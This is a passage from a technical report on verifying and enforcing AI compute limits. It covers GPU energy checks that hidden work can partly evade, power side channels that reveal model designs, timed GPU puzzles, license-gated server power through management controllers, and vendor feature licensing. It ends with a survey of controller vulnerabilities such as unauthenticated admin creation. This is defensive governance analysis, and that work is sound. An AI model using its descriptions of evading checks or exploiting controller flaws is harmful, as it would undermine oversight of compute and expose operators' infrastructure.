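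The researchers also showed that hidden work can pass the energy check. They made pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. In the most successful pair, the hidden work came to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

A verifier who knows more can lower the upper bound considerably. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

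| Additional assumption | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier repeats that work on its own hardware at the same clock speed, and its energy use matches to within 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a real language model that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
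| The GPU was already warmed up, with its data loaded | 0.059 |

No verifier could rely on the last figure today. Repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed; otherwise the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that nobody has a deployable way to establish the clock speed independently. A controller on a GB200 system reports it, which could be enough if the operator is cooperative, but the number comes from the GPU's own firmware. The third assumption is also debatable, since other useful work might need less energy than the two examples.

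The researchers studied one GPU at a time and didn't extend their analysis to a whole site. As a rough illustration, if 0.41 applied to every GPU at the example site, hidden work could reach 10^25 operations in about 35 days, nearly as fast as an open training run. At 0.059, it would take about eight months. Energy readings alone are therefore too weak to enforce a training threshold, though they could become useful if the verifier can repeat the declared work and trust the clock readings.

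### What the readings reveal about the operator's models

Rahman and Tajdari's counter readings contain no model parameters, training data or program code, which is why they describe the counters as privacy-preserving. Power readings can still reveal information about a model's design.

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded a GPU's power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes while it ran transformers, the type of model behind most modern AI. Their software, which didn't need administrator rights, used these readings to identify the model's family with an average accuracy of more than 89%, and the number of layers and attention heads in its design with 100% accuracy.

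The software chose from a limited set of models and configurations it had already learned, so identifying a secret new design would be harder. The researchers also let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each recording. An agent that reads power once a second or less often would probably reveal less, but it could still reveal something.

After the researchers reported the problem, Nvidia said that customers should disable telemetry for more sensitive uses, such as confidential computing. Governance can therefore conflict with confidentiality, because a governance agent needs telemetry to stay on, perhaps most of all for the models that companies want to keep secret.

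Even from coarse readings, a competitor could learn when a company started a large training run, how many GPUs it used, and how often the run stopped. A verifier that collected raw readings from many companies would be an obvious target for spies, so it should delete them soon after checking them and keep them longer only when it is investigating an alarm. Collecting one-minute summaries instead of raw readings would also help, because they would hide the fast changes that *Energon* used.

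### Timed puzzles when nobody trusts the counters

If the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU's counters, it could give the GPU a task and time the answer. A GPU that is busy with something else should take longer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested four kinds of task:

| Task | What it tests | Speed of detection | Extra load on the GPU |
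|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a number that solves a hash puzzle | Parallel computing and memory | Slow, needs many samples | High and continuous |
| Multiply large matrices | The units that do most AI arithmetic | Slow, needs many samples | High |
| Perform a long chain of calculations that must run in order | Sustained step-by-step computing | Medium | Continuous |
| Answer questions about data stored in GPU memory | Whether the data is still there | Fast | Brief, at random times |

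In one experiment, the hash puzzle ran on an older T4 GPU, first alone and then alongside language models of two sizes. The smaller model delayed the answers moderately, and the larger one delayed them more. In the memory task, the verifier first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. If the operator moves that data elsewhere to make room for other work, the next answer arrives late because the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower connection.

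The researchers describe these signals as rough indicators, not proof. A delay shows that other work is using the GPU, but not whether that work is training. The verifier also needs to know which GPU is responding. The researchers suggest identifying the GPU model from small rounding differences, but a GPU of the same model elsewhere would produce the same differences.

A controller couldn't run these puzzles alone, because ordinary controllers can't start programs on a GPU. The verifier would need software on the host, and the puzzles would use computing time that the operator could otherwise sell. The puzzles would therefore make most sense as occasional checks on servers whose GPUs are reported as idle. If such a GPU is repeatedly slow to solve them, the verifier has a good reason to compare its reported power with the rack meter's reading.

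## Making server power-on depend on a license

An agent that counts chips or reports their use can only inform the verifier of a violation. To stop a violation, the agent would have to keep off, or switch off, any server without a valid operating license. Controllers already switch servers on and off every day. The harder part is deciding how often the agent should check the license and what it should do when a check fails.

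### How a controller starts and stops a server

Redfish uses a single request, called a reset, for all power changes, and the sender specifies the type of reset. *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces* (Geissler, 2020) matches the main types to the older IPMI commands.

| Redfish reset type | IPMI equivalent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| On, ForceOn | Power up | Starts the host |
| GracefulShutdown | Soft off | Lets the operating system close down, then turns the host off |
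| ForceOff | Power down | Cuts the host's power immediately |
| GracefulRestart | None | Lets the operating system close down, then restarts it with the power still on |
| ForceRestart | Hard reset | Restarts the host immediately with the power still on |
| PowerCycle | Power cycle | Turns the power off and on again |

Server makers don't all interpret these reset types the same way. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX B200 pairs ForceRestart with the IPMI power cycle, not the hard reset. A hard reset restarts the host without turning it off, so a license check that runs only at power-on would miss it. The agent has to check before restarts too, and developers have to test each reset type on each server model. OpenBMC also has two alternative power-control programs, so developers may have to write the check twice.

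The controller mostly switches the server on and off by simulating a press of the power button. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* program reads a configuration file that lists the board's signal lines. One output line acts as the power button and another as the reset button, while input lines show whether the power is good and whether the host has finished its startup tests. In one OpenBMC (2020) board file, a normal press lasts 200 milliseconds. Holding the button down forces the power off. Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage* gives a default hold time of four seconds and confirms that the shutdown needs no response from the processor, so a crashed or hostile operating system can't prevent it.

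The physical power button often connects through the controller chip. An early version of OpenBMC's power control program relied on a feature of the AST2500 that passes each press straight to the output line, and a later version has an option to do the same in software. With either feature on, anyone could start the server by pressing the button, without a license check. The agent would have to turn the feature off and treat each press as a request to power on, although an owner with physical access may have other ways to start the server without going through the controller.

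The power-restore setting, which is easier to overlook, determines whether a server stays off, starts, or returns to its previous state when mains power comes back. After a power cut at the example site, 1,000 controllers might try to start their hosts within minutes, perhaps before the network is working. If every license had lapsed during the cut, no server could start until the connection to the verifier was back.

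### Why the agent would have to license whole servers

Some components have their own reset. According to Nvidia's documentation, BlueField, a network card with its own processor, has a separate controller that can reset the card's processor cores and network hardware. Nvidia's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* lists a separate Redfish entry for updating the GPU baseboard's firmware on GB200 systems, but this doesn't mean the baseboard can be switched off separately. On the DGX B200, Nvidia blocks the reset types ForceRestart, GracefulRestart and GracefulShutdown on the baseboard's own controller for security reasons.

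An agent therefore can't count on turning off the GPUs while the rest of the server keeps running. It might be able to lower their power limits, since the DGX B200 supports power capping over Redfish. That would slow the GPUs without stopping them.

Some controllers don't list GPUs while the host is off, so the agent would also have to license the server first and check its GPUs a few minutes later.

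### A licensing procedure, step by step

For the example site, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before the scheme starts, the verifier registers each controller. It records the public half of a key pair whose secret half never leaves the controller, along with the serial numbers of the server and its eight GPUs.
2. When someone tries to start the server, the agent holds the request and generates a fresh random number, the challenge.
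3. The agent signs a message containing the challenge, its identity, its firmware version and its latest GPU list, and sends it to the verifier.
4. The verifier compares the message with its register. If it approves, it signs a license that contains the same challenge, the controller's identity and a duration, such as 30 days.
5. The agent checks the signature using the verifier's public key, which is part of the controller's firmware. It also checks that the challenge and identity are its own.
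6. If everything matches, the agent lets the server start and begins a 30-day countdown. Once the host is running, it reads the GPU list again and reports any changes.
7. On day 25, the agent sends a new challenge and asks for a renewal. If that fails, it keeps trying and warns the operator.
8. If the countdown reaches zero, the agent takes whatever action the policy requires.

The signature prevents forged licenses, and the controller's identity prevents an operator from using one license on multiple servers. The challenge prevents operators from reusing or stockpiling licenses, because a license works only for the challenge that the agent has just generated. Challenges are very unlikely to repeat. Petrie (2025) calculates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a new 128-bit random number has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones.

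A countdown is safer than an expiry date, because an operator who runs the time server could keep a dated license valid forever by setting the clock back. But the controller can restart while the host keeps running, so the agent has to either save the countdown or replace it. If the agent saves it in ordinary flash, a hostile operator could restore an older copy. The agent could instead discard the countdown and request a new license after every restart, allowing the host to keep running for a few hours in the meantime. With four firmware updates a year, this would add 4,000 license requests annually across the site.

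### Licenses for the chip itself

Most of this procedure comes from proposals to license AI chips directly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from running without an up-to-date license.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that chips already in use might receive as a firmware update. Each license allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The example license allows 10^15, which would last an H100 about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, it checks its memory for an unused license and does not compute until it finds one. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero. The idea is called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection, and the operator could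 request licenses by email.

The chip also has to record which licenses it has used, in memory that the operator can't rewrite. Nvidia's product description suggests that the H100 has such memory, but Petrie is unsure how much of it is free and says it may be only tens or hundreds of bits. If each license used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at one license a week. As an alternative, Petrie proposes that the chip issue a new challenge each time it starts.

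Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six. But Nvidia, which opposes kill switches, would have to sign the firmware.

RAND, an American research institute, published a more general analysis in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its three components as a license, a meter that measures use, and a throttle that limits the chip when the license runs out. The meter could measure time, energy, arithmetic or memory transfers. A controller could measure time well and energy roughly, but not arithmetic or memory transfers.

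Ansari reports that RAND's throttle would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its license expired, instead of switching it off. The example site's 8,000 GPUs would then do the work of 80, which should be enough to save files and finish small tasks but not to continue a large training run. A controller could impose a harsher penalty than this throttle, which resembles the keys that hardware makers already sell to unlock extra features.

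A chip license also has the major advantage of staying with the chip. If a smuggler moved eight H100s from a licensed server to one without an agent, the controller's license would no longer restrict them. Petrie's later design is even harder to defeat. It would put thousands of small security blocks in each new chip, and each block would check for a license and control an essential function. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. A controller's license, by contrast, takes effect through a few signal lines on the server's board.

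The controller's advantage is that it could license existing servers without Nvidia's cooperation. The example site would also need only 1,000 licenses at a time instead of 8,000.

### Checking only at power-on

The simplest agent would check the license only when the server starts. Suppose the example site starts a 90-day training run with new 30-day licenses. The licenses expire on day 30, but no server needs to restart, so the run continues for another 60 days. At 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second, the site would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in those 60 days, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

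Hardware failures would force some servers to restart, but too few to matter much. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, about 100 of the 8,000 would fail during the run, in at most 100 servers. The operator could replace those servers with spares that still had valid licenses.

The agent therefore has to keep checking the license while the server runs. It also has to act on its own when the license expires, because a hostile operator could block a shutdown command from the verifier by unplugging the network cable. Petrie's security blocks also work as a deadman's switch, stopping the chip unless permission keeps arriving.

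### What happens when a license expires

Without a valid license, the agent could leave the server running but block its next start, shut it down after a warning, or shut it down immediately. The choice matters most when an honest operator's equipment fails.

| Policy | Network is down at expiry | Clock jumps ahead, if the license uses dates | New board with an unregistered controller |
|---|---|---|---|
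| Refuse the next start | Running work continues, but a server that restarts stays off | No effect until the server restarts | Server stays off until the verifier registers the controller |
| Warn, then shut down | Staff have several days to restore the connection | Staff have several days to correct the clock | Server could run for a few days on a provisional license |
| Shut down immediately | Running work stops, even if the verifier would have renewed the license | All servers with the wrong time stop at once | Server stays off until the verifier registers the controller |

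Refusing the next start does the least damage and would suit a trial, but it doesn't stop a server that is already running. The best general policy is a warning followed by a shutdown, because immediate shutdown gives the verifier only a few days' advantage and turns small faults into outages.

The warning period can fit within the license term. In the procedure above, warnings begin on day 25 if the renewal fails, and the operator has until day 30 to fix the problem. If the problem remains, the agent would send a GracefulShutdown so that programs can save their work, wait ten minutes, and then use ForceOff on any server still running. If the agent first detects the problem at expiry, as it might after a clock error, it should still give five days of warnings before shutting servers down.

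Provisional licenses for replacement boards are riskier, because a hostile operator could keep swapping boards to get more licenses. Having the operator register its spare boards with the verifier in advance would be better.

### How often lawful servers would stop

Even a small error rate is likely to stop some servers wrongly at a large site. Suppose 0.1% of renewals fail wrongly, each failure is independent, and each one stops a server. If 1,000 servers each renew three times during a 90-day run, the expected number of wrongful stops is three, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

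One stopped server can interrupt the whole run, because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. If the operator loses an hour each time swapping in a spare server and returning to the last saved copy, three stops waste 24,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.14% of the run. A company could tolerate that, but a single stop could be much more serious for a hospital whose diagnostic software runs on the server.

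Shorter licenses give the verifier faster control but create more chances for error. The table assumes the same 0.1% failure rate and one renewal per license period.

| License length | Renewals in 90 days | Expected wrongful stops | Most operations the site could perform after the verifier decides not to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90,000 | 90 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 7 days | About 13,000 | 13 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
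| 30 days | 3,000 | 3 | 8.3 × 10^24 |

With 30-day licenses, a site could do most of a threshold-sized training run after the verifier had decided to stop it. Weekly licenses look better if the agent can retry failed renewals, since most network faults don't last for days. Retries won't help with lasting errors, such as a wrong serial number in the verifier's register. If one failure in ten is a lasting error that nobody corrects in time, the chance of at least one wrongful stop with 30-day licenses is still about 26%. That chance falls below 5% only if no more than about one renewal in 58,000 ends in a wrongful stop.

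Failures that aren't independent could be more serious. Suppose instead that each round of renewals has a 0.1% chance of a software error that rejects all 1,000 requests. The chance of any wrongful stop during the run falls to 0.3%, but such an error would stop the whole site. The expected number of stopped servers is still three, so a verifier that looked only at the average would miss the difference.

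### Grace periods, appeals and critical services

A grace period should be long enough for staff to find another way to deliver the license. Petrie suggests that licenses last for days so that operators have time to restore communication, and mentions satellite links and physically transporting storage devices as backups. Since a license is a small file, someone could carry 1,000 challenges out on a USB drive and bring 1,000 licenses back. A site with no outside network connection could routinely renew this way.

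Appeals take longer than repairs. If the verifier refuses to renew a license because it suspects unlawful training, the operator may have an innocent explanation, and someone other than the official who refused should hear it. But if the site keeps running during the appeal, it can perform 1.9 × 10^24 operations each week. Because each server has its own license, the verifier could compromise by renewing the licenses for, say, 100 of the 1,000 servers. This would maintain some service for the operator's customers while cutting the site's training capacity by 90%.

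Some services, such as software for emergency calls or hospital diagnosis, should not stop over a licensing dispute. Because each license covers a whole server, the operator would have to run these services on servers designated as exempt. A hostile operator might label its training servers as critical, but a limit on the number of exempt servers would contain the risk. If the limit were 20 servers, their 160 GPUs would need about five years to perform 10^25 operations.

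### Stolen keys and mass shutdowns

Anyone who stole a signing key could issue licenses to any server, including smuggled ones. In some designs, the thief could also stop lawful servers. If the agent obeys signed shutdown orders, the thief could send one to every site that uses the key. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip rejects any license numbered lower than the last one it used, so a forged license with a very high number could make it reject genuine ones from then on. The procedure above avoids both problems because it has no shutdown order and uses challenges instead of license numbers.

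Even then, the verifier would have to stop using the stolen key. If the firmware recognized only that key, operators would have to update every controller before its license ran out. Including a second public key in the firmware from the start would let the verifier switch keys without stopping lawful servers. The agent would also have to stop accepting the first key, or the thieves could keep using it. Petrie's later paper recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects fewer of them. The same approach would work for servers.

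An attacker could also stop servers without stealing the key, by destroying every copy of it or disabling the service that issues licenses. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Spreading out the renewal dates would limit the damage from a license service outage. If the example site's servers renewed on different days, about 40 would be due each day. None would stop during the first five days of an outage, and then about 40 a day would stop until the service recovered. If they all had the same expiry date, the whole site could stop at once. But a large training run might fail repeatedly as its servers stopped on different days, so it may be better to spread the dates across sites or jobs than across the servers in one run.

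Some proposals would make it possible to stop many sites at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a controllable pause button that governments or international bodies could use to halt AI development. Other designs limit what anyone could do remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes blocking chips that miss a regular firmware update, for example one due every three months. It would also let a chip destroy its secrets if someone opened its enclosure, but it keeps that mechanism separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

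Ansari sees the main objection to remote disablement as political, because many governments would refuse to let a foreign authority switch off their computers. Requiring several parties to sign each license would reduce this concern and make a stolen key less useful, but it could also make renewals less reliable. Suppose each of three signers is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must sign, about 3% of renewal attempts fail. If any two are enough, only about 0.03% fail, and no single country can stop a site by refusing to sign.

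## How server makers license features on their controllers

Server makers already sell feature licenses, which are keys or files that unlock extra functions of the controller, such as remote control of the server's screen. The controller keeps those functions off until someone installs the license. These schemes are the closest working precedent for an operating license, although they are a much better precedent for the mechanics of licensing than for enforcing a license against a hostile operator.

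### What the licenses unlock

Every HPE server comes with iLO Standard, a free set of functions that includes a remote power button and a text-only view of the screen while the server starts. The paid license, iLO Advanced, adds a full remote console and virtual media, which lets an administrator start the server from a disk image stored elsewhere. A sample license record in HPE's *iLO License service*, a reference page for developers, has separate on/off entries for 23 functions, one of which appears to be power regulation.

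Dell sells its current controller, iDRAC10, in three tiers. Core is free. Enterprise adds the remote console, virtual media and a lockdown mode that blocks configuration changes. Datacenter adds telemetry streaming, GPU telemetry and advanced power management. Dell's *OpenManage Portfolio Software Licensing Guide* (2026) lists Enterprise at $1,394 and Datacenter at $1,785 if the customer buys the license with the server, and slightly more if they buy it later. Datacenter is the default on Dell's XE servers, the line that includes its eight-GPU machines.

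These tiers affect what a governance agent could do on servers already in use. Switching a server on and off needs no paid license on HPE's controllers or on Dell's older iDRAC9, so a missing license wouldn't prevent the agent from withholding power. Counting and monitoring GPUs could be harder. Dell's iDRAC9 feature list groups GPU inventory with telemetry streaming, which requires the Datacenter tier. HPE lists GPU monitoring and telemetry streaming as iLO 6 features but doesn't say whether they need iLO Advanced, so developers should test an unlicensed server.

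If the example site's servers had iDRAC9 without the Datacenter tier, upgrading all 1,000 would cost about $1.46 million at the list price of $1,464 each. That is $183 per GPU, which is little compared with the price of an H100, but a policy requiring the readings would have to specify who pays.

An administrator can also uninstall an HPE license with a single Redfish request. An agent that relies on licensed functions should therefore report changes to the license, or the verifier could mistake a licensing problem for a broken sensor.

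### How a license reaches a server

Dell's procedure looks a lot like the one an operating license would need:

1. The customer buys licenses, which appear in the customer's online Dell account.
2. The customer assigns each license to a server by its Service Tag, the short code Dell uses to identify a machine. Dell calls this binding, and customers can do it in bulk.
3. The customer downloads the license files and installs them over Redfish, through the controller's web page or from a USB drive. For larger sites, Dell sells a management console that can handle about 8,000 servers.
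4. The controller checks the file and either unlocks the functions or rejects it.

The last step needs no internet connection because the file contains the information the controller needs for its check. According to Dell, the controller rejects a license that has expired, belongs to another server's Service Tag, is corrupted, or is already installed. It also rejects a leased license whose start date hasn't arrived. Licenses for one generation of Dell server don't work on another.

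HPE's procedure is simpler and ties the license to the server less tightly. The customer receives a 25-character key and enters it on the controller or sends it over Redfish. With some license types, one key covers many servers. Large customers can sign a volume agreement and activate licenses as they need them. HPE's *Volume Licensing Program (AKA Program) Request Form* sets a minimum of 100 licenses for such an agreement.

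HPE's terms tie each license to one server for that server's life and forbid transfers. But some keys work on many servers, and a shared key can't be used to identify a particular server. HPE must therefore be relying at least partly on contracts and purchase records to enforce the limit for these keys. An operator that paid for 900 licenses might find that the same key works on all 1,000 of its servers.

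| | HPE iLO Advanced | Dell iDRAC9 |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer installs | A 25-character key | A license file |
| Servers it covers | One per license, but one key can cover many licenses | One, identified by its Service Tag |
| How long it lasts | The life of the server | The life of the server |
| Trial license | 90 days | 30 days, once per product |
| If the customer loses it | Retrieve the key from HPE's portal | Download the file again from Dell |

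HPE sells iLO Advanced with one or three years of support. That term applies only to the support, so the functions keep working after it ends, but HPE no longer helps with them.

### Trials and subscriptions that expire

An operating license has to expire, so trial licenses are a better precedent for it than permanent ones. Dell offers 30-day trials of the Enterprise and Datacenter tiers. A customer can import a trial only once per product, so some part of the system keeps a record of the first import. An operating license would rely on its fresh challenge, rather than such a record, to prevent reuse.

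Dell also sells a one- or three-year subscription for managing whole racks. The customer installs a license on each server's controller. If one server lacks an active license, the management console withholds the paid functions from the entire rack. These functions include rack-level telemetry and turning equipment on and off in sequence.

The console warns the customer three months before the subscription expires, one month before, and on the day. It then disables everything the subscription had enabled. Dell's salespeople can grant free extensions on request, which is reasonable when a customer's paperwork is late. A verifier would need stricter rules, because a few extra weeks could be enough to finish a training run.

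Expiry can affect safety as well. Without a subscription, Dell's console still detects leaks in a liquid-cooled rack but doesn't turn off pumps in response. The designers of an operating license would similarly have to choose which protective functions continue after it lapses. For a governance scheme, the cautious choice is to keep all of them, because leak damage to a rack doesn't improve compliance.

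The harshest example is Dell's Secure Enterprise Key Manager, which lets a server's controller obtain the keys for its encrypted drives from a central key server. Dell warns that if the license for this feature expires and the server has no full license to replace it, the data on the drive becomes inaccessible. A lapsed controller license can therefore already stop a server from doing useful work, and Dell's customers accept that risk because they want the encryption.

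### Restoring a license after a repair

Replacing a server's main circuit board usually replaces its controller too. Dell's Easy Restore feature keeps a copy of the Service Tag, all licenses and the main settings in a separate memory chip, which is in the front panel or, on blade servers, in a small management card. When the server starts with a new board, it finds the copy and can restore the licenses without a new purchase.

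The replacement board has to be blank, because a customer can't assign the server's Service Tag to a used board that already has one. A server repaired with second-hand parts may therefore have one Service Tag on its label and a different one in its controller. Under a governance scheme, this would look like tampering, so the verifier should ask for repair records before sending an inspector.

HPE customers may have to reinstall the license key themselves after a board replacement. *ILO License missed on board replacement* (2012), a post on HPE's community forum, describes a customer who lost the license with the old board and had no written copy. One old post is weak evidence of how often this happens. HPE now urges customers to register their keys on its portal so they can retrieve them.

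Easy Restore is convenient because the license follows an identifier that can be moved to a new board. This would be a weakness in an operating license, because a hostile operator would have a reason to move a licensed identity to another machine, while a Dell customer gains little by moving a license worth $1,464. The operating-license procedure avoids this weakness by using a secret key that never leaves the controller, so every replacement board needs a new registration.

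### Why some keys are easier to forge

The simplest way to check a license key is with a shared secret. The maker uses a secret number to create each key, and the controller uses the same number to check it. Because every controller stores this number, someone who extracts it from one machine can make keys for all the others.

The operating license would use a public-key signature, which avoids this problem. The controller contains only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so taking a controller apart doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

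The length of a license limits how the controller can check it. A key of 25 letters and digits can hold at most about 129 bits. A common modern signature takes 512 bits, or about 100 such characters, not counting the details of what the license allows. HPE's short key therefore can't contain an ordinary signature, and the controller must check it some other way. HPE's sample record has a section for a confirmation code from an HPE service, along with the server's serial number and chip ID, but the code is blank. Dell's license files are large enough to hold a signature, but Dell's licensing guide doesn't explain how the controller authenticates them.

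Whether controllers share a key also matters for the other secrets they store. Moore found that Supermicro controllers with firmware from ATEN all encrypt their stored passwords with the same key, which is part of the firmware. Lenovo's controllers use a different key for each board, so a thief who obtained one key could read only that board's passwords.

### How far the precedent goes

Ordinary controllers can check permissions offline, reject licenses issued for other machines, and turn features off when a license expires. Dell and HPE have licensed features this way across several generations of servers, which shows that a controller's modest processor is enough to enforce a license.

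Feature licenses mostly control management functions, though, and a server without one still runs its programs at full speed. The encrypted disks are one exception. Another is HPE's Core Boosting, which lets certain Intel processors keep more of their cores running at high speed and works only with iLO Advanced. This is the closest either company comes to licensing computation, but a server without the license loses only the extra speed.

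The biggest difference is in the buyer's incentives. Suppose the example site's GPUs cost $25,000 each, or $200 million in total. An operator who forged Datacenter licenses for every server would save about $1.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the GPUs, and would risk a lawsuit and a dispute with the company that repairs its servers, so most businesses would pay for the licenses. By contrast, an operator who defeated an operating license would be able to use all 8,000 GPUs for work that the verifier had forbidden.

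A low rate of forgery would therefore be poor evidence that the licenses are secure, because few customers may have a good reason to attack them.

Server makers can also enforce their terms by auditing customers, refusing support or billing for unlicensed servers. A verifier may lack these options, and a smuggler who bought the servers through a shell company has no support contract to lose. Even with a cooperative operator, the damage from a leaked key is harder for a verifier to repair than for a server maker. A server maker can recover lost revenue later, but a verifier can't undo a training run, and other parties to a treaty might doubt every license issued with the leaked key.

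The makers' experience also provides little evidence about the risk of wrongful shutdowns. Most feature licenses never need renewal, and even one-year subscriptions would require only 1,000 renewals a year at the example site, compared with about 12,000 for thirty-day operating licenses. A failed operating license renewal would stop a whole server rather than remove a chart from an administrator's screen, so error rates that Dell's customers tolerate might be far too high for operating licenses.

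### What a governance scheme could reuse

The delivery system is the most useful part, because a verifier could also use it to distribute operating licenses. Dell's customers can already assign licenses to servers in bulk, carry the files into a site with no internet connection, and install them with standard tools.

HPE can give a controller a permanent identity at the factory, called an IDevID, which the server uses to authenticate to a customer's network. A verifier could also use it to register controllers and recognize them later. But customers have to request an IDevID when they order the server, so many existing machines may lack one.

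Dell's Secured Component Verification provides a factory-signed certificate that lists the unique IDs of a server's components. It costs $99 on older servers and comes with the Enterprise and Datacenter tiers on new ones. If the list includes GPUs, the verifier could use it as a starting register that the operator didn't write. The register would need updating after repairs, because the certificate describes the server as it left the factory.

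The license check itself would need more work, because a server maker would have to build the operating-license procedure into its firmware and prevent its own sales staff from issuing or extending those licenses. Dell and HPE have the engineers and signing systems to do this, but they have no commercial reason to under their present licensing schemes, since a customer who pays for a remote console wants the server to keep running.

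## Known flaws and implants in management controllers

A governance agent on the controller would share a processor, memory and storage with the rest of the firmware, so an intruder who took over the firmware would control the agent too. Attackers have broken into controllers running HPE or AMI firmware, and researchers have found serious flaws in every other major firmware family.

The more access an intruder gains, the more of the agent's work would fail. Someone with administrator access can turn servers off, but the agent still runs as its developers wrote it. Someone who can run code on the controller can change the agent's reports, and an intruder who alters the firmware can keep those reports false through restarts and updates. Some intruders can go on to take over the host.

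Published flaws have CVE numbers, which include the year of registration, and most have a severity score of up to 10.

### Two broad studies of controller firmware

Nvidia's security researchers analyzed a widely used firmware package from AMI that also runs on some Nvidia systems. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that, without the source code, they found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. The firmware lacked standard protections against memory errors, such as placing programs at random addresses and refusing to run data as code. Nvidia considers these protections basic in modern systems and says their absence made the exploits much easier to write. It reported the flaws to AMI so that AMI could patch them. Moore dates the researchers' public talk to 2023.

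In a much broader 2026 study, Moore confirmed 123 findings in firmware from 40 vendors. Nine were critical, 14 were high severity and 100 were medium or lower. Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight of the vendors.

The total slightly overstates the problem for servers, because 20 of the findings concern Lantronix and Eaton, which are better known for remote-console and power equipment. Moore had physical servers from only two vendors (nine machines of five models), so the evidence for other vendors comes mostly from reading decompiled code and running it in emulation.

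Language models did much of the work, processing 38 billion tokens (small pieces of text) over about a month. Half of the tokens were used to measure devices at scale and only 6% to develop exploits. Moore also gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware and compared their answers on 12 issues, rechecking each one against the code. All eight models found six of the issues, but two issues were each found by only one model.

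Most of the project's leads were wrong. Moore gives five examples of suspected flaws that proved harmless, three of which had already been written up as draft advisories. To catch such errors, Moore ran several models on the same code, looked for agreement between them, rated severity by hand and tested on real hardware where possible. An attacker would need less care, since one working flaw is enough.

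runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, a notice from Moore's company, names eight affected product families. They include five of the six that an agent would have to cover: OpenBMC, iLO, iDRAC, MegaRAC and Supermicro's own firmware. The sixth, Lenovo's XCC, is not on the list, but the same project came across a serious flaw there that was already public. todb (2026), in *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*, describes it as a way to gain root privileges, meaning complete control of the controller's operating system.

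### Entry without a password

The best-documented recent case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware with the maximum severity score of 10. The security firm Eclypsium found it and disclosed it in March 2025. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a remote attacker could create an administrator account without logging in, and the disclosure included code demonstrating this.

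On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Moore notes that it was the first controller flaw in the catalog. An operator whose server maker rebrands MegaRAC could have the vulnerable firmware without having heard of AMI.

Cisco disclosed a similar problem in its own controllers in 2026. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a flaw, with a severity score of 9.8, that let an outsider change any user's password, including an administrator's.

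Attackers can also get in through IPMI, whose login procedure has had publicly known defects since 2013. The new flaws Moore found include mistakes in the order in which controllers accept login messages. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) lists HPE and Supermicro products among those affected, along with OpenBMC and systems based on it from H3C and Nvidia.

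Some controllers also fail to protect a session after login. They agree with the administrator's computer to sign and encrypt messages, but then accept messages that are neither signed nor encrypted. An intruder on the management network can therefore give commands in someone else's session. Moore found this flaw in three vendors' separate code. *BMC software fails to validate IPMI session*, an earlier security notice, had already described session hijacking in several manufacturers' controllers.

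At the example site, an intruder with administrator access could turn off all 1,000 lawful servers without a forged license or a stolen signing key. The site would lose 192,000 GPU-hours for each day of downtime. An administrator login alone wouldn't let the intruder start an unlicensed server, unless the license check runs in an outside polling program.

The intruder could delete the agent's account or turn off the service it uses, so counting and usage reporting would more likely stop than become false. Sometimes an attacker can stop them without logging in. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* covers a flaw that let anyone on the network disrupt the web service of IBM's OpenBMC firmware. If an attacker stopped reports from the whole site this way, the verifier would have to explain 8,000 missing GPUs, and the seven-day inspection rule would be of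 little use.

Another IBM flaw undermines one of the more cautious designs for an agent, a polling program with a read-only account. According to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868*, read-only users of its OpenBMC firmware could give themselves administrator privileges. A verifier with read-only accounts at many sites could have used the flaw to take control of the controllers at all of them, as could anyone who stole its passwords. IBM has released a fix, but operators might reasonably worry about similar flaws in the future.

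A hostile operator gains little from any of these flaws, because it already has the administrator password. They mainly endanger cooperative and careless operators, whose servers an outsider could disrupt.

### Full control of the controller

Running code on the controller is more serious than logging in to it as an administrator, because an intruder's code can change the functions that the firmware offers instead of only using them.

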